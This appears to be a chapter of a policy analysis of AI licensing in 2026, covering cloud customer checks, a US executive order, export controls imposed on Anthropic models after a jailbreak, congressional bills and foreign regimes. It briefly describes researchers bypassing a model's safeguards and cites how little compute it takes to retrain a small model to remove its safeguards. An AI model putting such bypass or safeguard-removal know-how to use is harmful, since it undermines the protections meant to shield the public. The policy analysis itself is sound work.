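A government can also act earlier, through the cloud providers that rent out computers, because they could not overlook an order large enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 32,000 chips for 90 days.

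Banks already have to verify who their customers are, and cloud providers could do the same. A provider would identify each customer and its owners, keep a record of very large orders, report those above a threshold to the government, and refuse or cut off customers the government had barred. This might detect a developer that would never apply for a licence.

The United States has come close to requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. An order from January 2021 told the Commerce Department to impose this requirement. President Biden's 2023 AI order added a requirement to report foreigners who train large models, and the department proposed detailed rules in 2024. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

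Checks on customers who rent chips have large gaps. Google and other companies with their own data centres don't need to rent. A customer can split a job between providers or go to one in a country that doesn't require the checks. The provider also sees how many chips the customer uses but not what the model is learning.

Customer checks are weakest against people who alter an existing model. The heaviest retraining in the tests by O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion weights. At roughly six operations per weight for each token, that takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one chip of the kind described above could do in about nine hours. The checks could therefore help enforce a licence for building a frontier model, but not a rule against removing a small model's safeguards.

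### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Because the test measures only hacking ability, it would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

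In the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose which "trusted partners" would get the model early.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* explains, though news reports often described this as a 30-day review before public release. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and no limit on how long they can have a model to themselves, so a company and the government could agree never to release it to anyone else.

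Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The president probably had little choice. The order cites no law that would allow compulsory licensing, and Just Security expects that courts would quickly have blocked a licensing scheme without such a law.

The Congressional Research Service warns of three weaknesses in a voluntary scheme: a major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the danger. In an essay reported on 10 June in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Dario Amodei called instead for compulsory testing and wrote that the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed".

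### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two days later the government reversed a release by Anthropic. Officials had learned that Amazon's researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. They asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

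Because export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, the order also covered foreign staff and users there. Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the models for everyone, including Americans.

The government's stated reason was that hostile users might jailbreak the models and use them for attacks. The worry was serious because a broad enough jailbreak could have given anyone with a Fable account the abilities of Mythos 5.

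The evidence behind the order was much narrower. Anthropic reproduced the one demonstration attack with weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. If that is right, the reported technique added almost no risk, because attackers could get the same results elsewhere, including from a Chinese company that the order didn't reach.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. A small bypass may be an early sign of a larger one, and officials couldn't be sure that Amazon's researchers had found the worst. So the finding doesn't prove that a precaution was unreasonable. But someone could have given the same tasks to a few older models before the order took effect, probably within a day, and a licensing law could require that comparison. Anthropic also says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards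 and Innovation (CAISI) later judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited "significant progress" in the talks with Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic retrained a classifier to block the reported technique. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

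Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It asked for legislation that would apply equally to every frontier developer.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent officials customers' names and received feedback on them. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. Altman called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

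OpenAI's tests had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, could discover the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but not produce a working one. OpenAI therefore judged that the model was below the company's own "Critical" level for hacking. The government has not published a standard that outsiders could compare with this judgement.

Agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which Anthropic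 had left out of pre-release testing of a model in September.

In early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet*, which reports the deadline, also says that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

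### Whether this amounts to licensing

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to a request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and a company that expects to be punished for refusing has not really volunteered.

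Conner also calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the June order. They don't contradict its literal text, because section 3(c) says only that the section itself doesn't authorise licensing, and the Commerce Department used separate powers. But developers who relied on the order's promise of a voluntary system had reason to feel misled ten days later.

The separate powers also leave a company with few ways to object. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the usual public consultation and judicial review, although a company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution. An ordinary licensing law would usually give the company a procedure and a right of appeal.

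Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, objects mainly to the lack of a standard. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he writes that nobody knows what a company must do to get a model approved, and that the administration itself doesn't seem to know. A developer that doesn't know the requirements may delay a safe model, or spend its effort on pleasing officials instead of improving safeguards. According to SmarterX's summary, Ball proposes that government-certified auditors check each company against its own published safety framework. The December deadline for hiring auditors is a step in that direction.

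Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines the government giving the Republican Party early access to a model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. A president could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. Conner gives no evidence that either has happened, but argues that the public might never find out if it did. He also mentions the administration's long dispute with Anthropic over military uses, which makes it harder to trust that officials judged Fable 5 only on its dangers.

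Just Security adds that the leading developers may like this arrangement because they help write the framework, have access to officials, and would find the label "trusted partner" worth money. One law firm has already advised companies to approach agencies early and position themselves to receive the label.

The government has a reasonable case. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and a hacking tool can do damage before a committee can hold a hearing. The restrictions were short, and both companies' models reached the public within three weeks. Some of the secrecy is also sensible, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test, and an attacker could learn what officials look for. *Fable 5 is back* (2026) cites a Tom's Hardware report in which David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government imposed the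 controls. Even Conner accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, and that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos.

This supports having an emergency power, but not keeping the rules for its use secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simple measure of computing or capability, so that developers at least know whether to expect a government review. Conner would add compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to overturn a restriction. None of these changes would have stopped officials from acting on 12 June.

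### Bills in Congress

Several bills would put government powers over releases into law. On 4 June Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July.

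The FRONTIER Act would require more of larger companies. Any developer that trains a large enough model would have to publish a report on it and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. Licensed evaluators would assess developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the act as a "visibility bill at heart" that also includes an emergency authority.

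In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were drafting a separate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports urged the senators to let the government, not companies, set the standards and to leave states free to go further. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

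In October Anthropic showed lawmakers its own draft bill, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which draws on a Politico report. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to suspend a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or badly hurting more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds the FRONTIER Act uses. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

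This draft would make a repeat of the June order difficult. A jailbreak that revealed only what older models could already do would not meet the test, and the department would have to convince a judge. But it is hard to prove that a danger is "imminent" when it depends on what unknown users will do. A model could be good enough at hacking to disable a power grid even if no one could show that an attack was about to happen. If the judge waited for that evidence, the order might come too late. The draft would also stop other federal agencies from suspending models under the framework.

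Two stronger bills appeared in December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them, which makes it a licensing law in the strict sense. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, and require people to stay involved in AI research.

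| Proposal | Who examines models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | By asking a judge |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent evaluators | Through an emergency power |
| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluators | By refusing approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the company | By order of the commerce secretary |

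Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the December bills, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately. Eighteen months is more than four times the average lag Epoch AI found between the best closed and open-weight models, so abilities that only one company has when the bill passes could be free to download before the examinations begin.

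American states have legislated more quickly but have mostly chosen milder rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. California's SB 53, for example, does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

### Europe, China and Britain

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require approval before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a model off the European market.

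China comes closer to licensing. Since August 2023, any company offering the Chinese public an AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The assessment mostly covers political and other forbidden content. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by a Beijing company, refused none of the hacking tasks in the UK institute's tests. Licensing reduces only the dangers that examiners look for, and officials may care more about criticism of the government than about attacks on foreign computers.

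Britain has relied mainly on voluntary testing. A parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI law, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

### Would licences protect the largest companies?

A licence requirement can keep small competitors out. A $20 million examination would take 0.2% of a $10 billion research budget but 20% of a $100 million one. Large companies can also afford the lawyers and former officials who know how to get a model approved.

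Jeremy Howard argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, that if the law lets only a few companies hold the full versions of powerful models, it creates an imbalance of power that society can't sustain. His reason is that people with the full version of a model have far more power than those who use it through a restricted service.

Lawmakers have tried to solve the cost problem by exempting small developers. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office, argues that tying the rules to heavy research spending lets smaller companies build products instead of dealing with red tape. This works well for a start-up making an accounting assistant, but less well for a small company that cheaply retrains someone else's model to write attacks, since the exemption could cover that company too. The exemption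 also doesn't resolve Howard's objection, because it doesn't give outsiders access to the most powerful models.

### Whether publishing a model is speech

In the United States, the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before publication. Courts have not settled whether it protects the publication of model weights. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. A panel of federal appeals judges ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place.

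Programmers read source code to learn how a method works, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so a court might treat weights more like a machine than an essay. The government would have a stronger case for restricting a model because of what it can do, such as breaking into a hospital's network, than because of the opinions in its answers.

Officials could also use approval to influence those answers. The James Madison Institute warns that a government with the power to hold back a model could demand political concessions in return for approval. It prefers the voluntary testing that CAISI already does. Conner has the same fear about the secret framework. A law could reduce this risk by limiting examiners to named dangers and requiring them to publish their reasons.

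In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film licensing case, the Supreme Court required censors to go to court quickly and prove that a film was unprotected. If judges applied similar rules to AI models, Anthropic's October draft would fit them better than the MONITOR Act, because it would require the government to start the case. A limit on selling a hosted service usually has more legal support than a limit on publishing.

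### Choosing a threshold

No threshold of training compute separates safe models from dangerous ones. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The FRONTIER Act's July threshold could therefore miss some of the most capable models.

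The July text would also make this hard to correct, because it lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Its drafters presumably wanted to stop regulators from extending the law to ever smaller companies. But the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, and if it falls to a sixth of today's level by next year, a fixed threshold will cover fewer dangerous models.

Supporters can reply that the compute threshold only decides which models to examine, so it can be crude if the examination is good. This is a fair defence of a low threshold, which subjects some harmless models to examination, but not of a high one, which lets dangerous models avoid it. A regulator could start at 10²⁵, as the EU did, and quickly clear models that score low on a short test of dangerous skills.

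Capability tests can miss a large change made in small steps if examiners compare each model only with its latest rivals. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem. It excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere, but other general-purpose models don't count as sources, so a developer couldn't excuse a dangerous answer on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot also gives it.

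### If development moves abroad

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell theirs abroad. The direct delay was small, since Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, about a sixth of a four-month lead, and Anthropic could keep developing its next model in the meantime. The loss of trust may matter more. A bank in Frankfurt that lost Fable overnight has a good reason to run an open-weight model, perhaps a Chinese one, because American officials can't shut it off.

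Developers can't avoid every licence by moving. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model, and an American law could work the same way. A company that left California would then still be covered unless it gave up its American customers. Such a law wouldn't stop Americans from downloading weights published on a foreign website, or a criminal in a third country from using those weights to attack an American hospital.

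Countries would need to agree on rules to close that gap. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace automated AI development.

On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain plans to pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). A G20 agreement would include the United States and China, which build nearly all the leading models, but a group that large usually agrees on principles more easily than on inspections.

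The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

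An incident channel between the United States and China could stop one from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't prevent either from releasing a dangerous model. To prevent that, each government would need a way to check the other and the power to restrain its own companies. China can already refuse to register a public AI service. The United States would have to rely on export controls and informal requests, which a court or the next president could undo, so a licensing law might make an American promise of restraint more believable.
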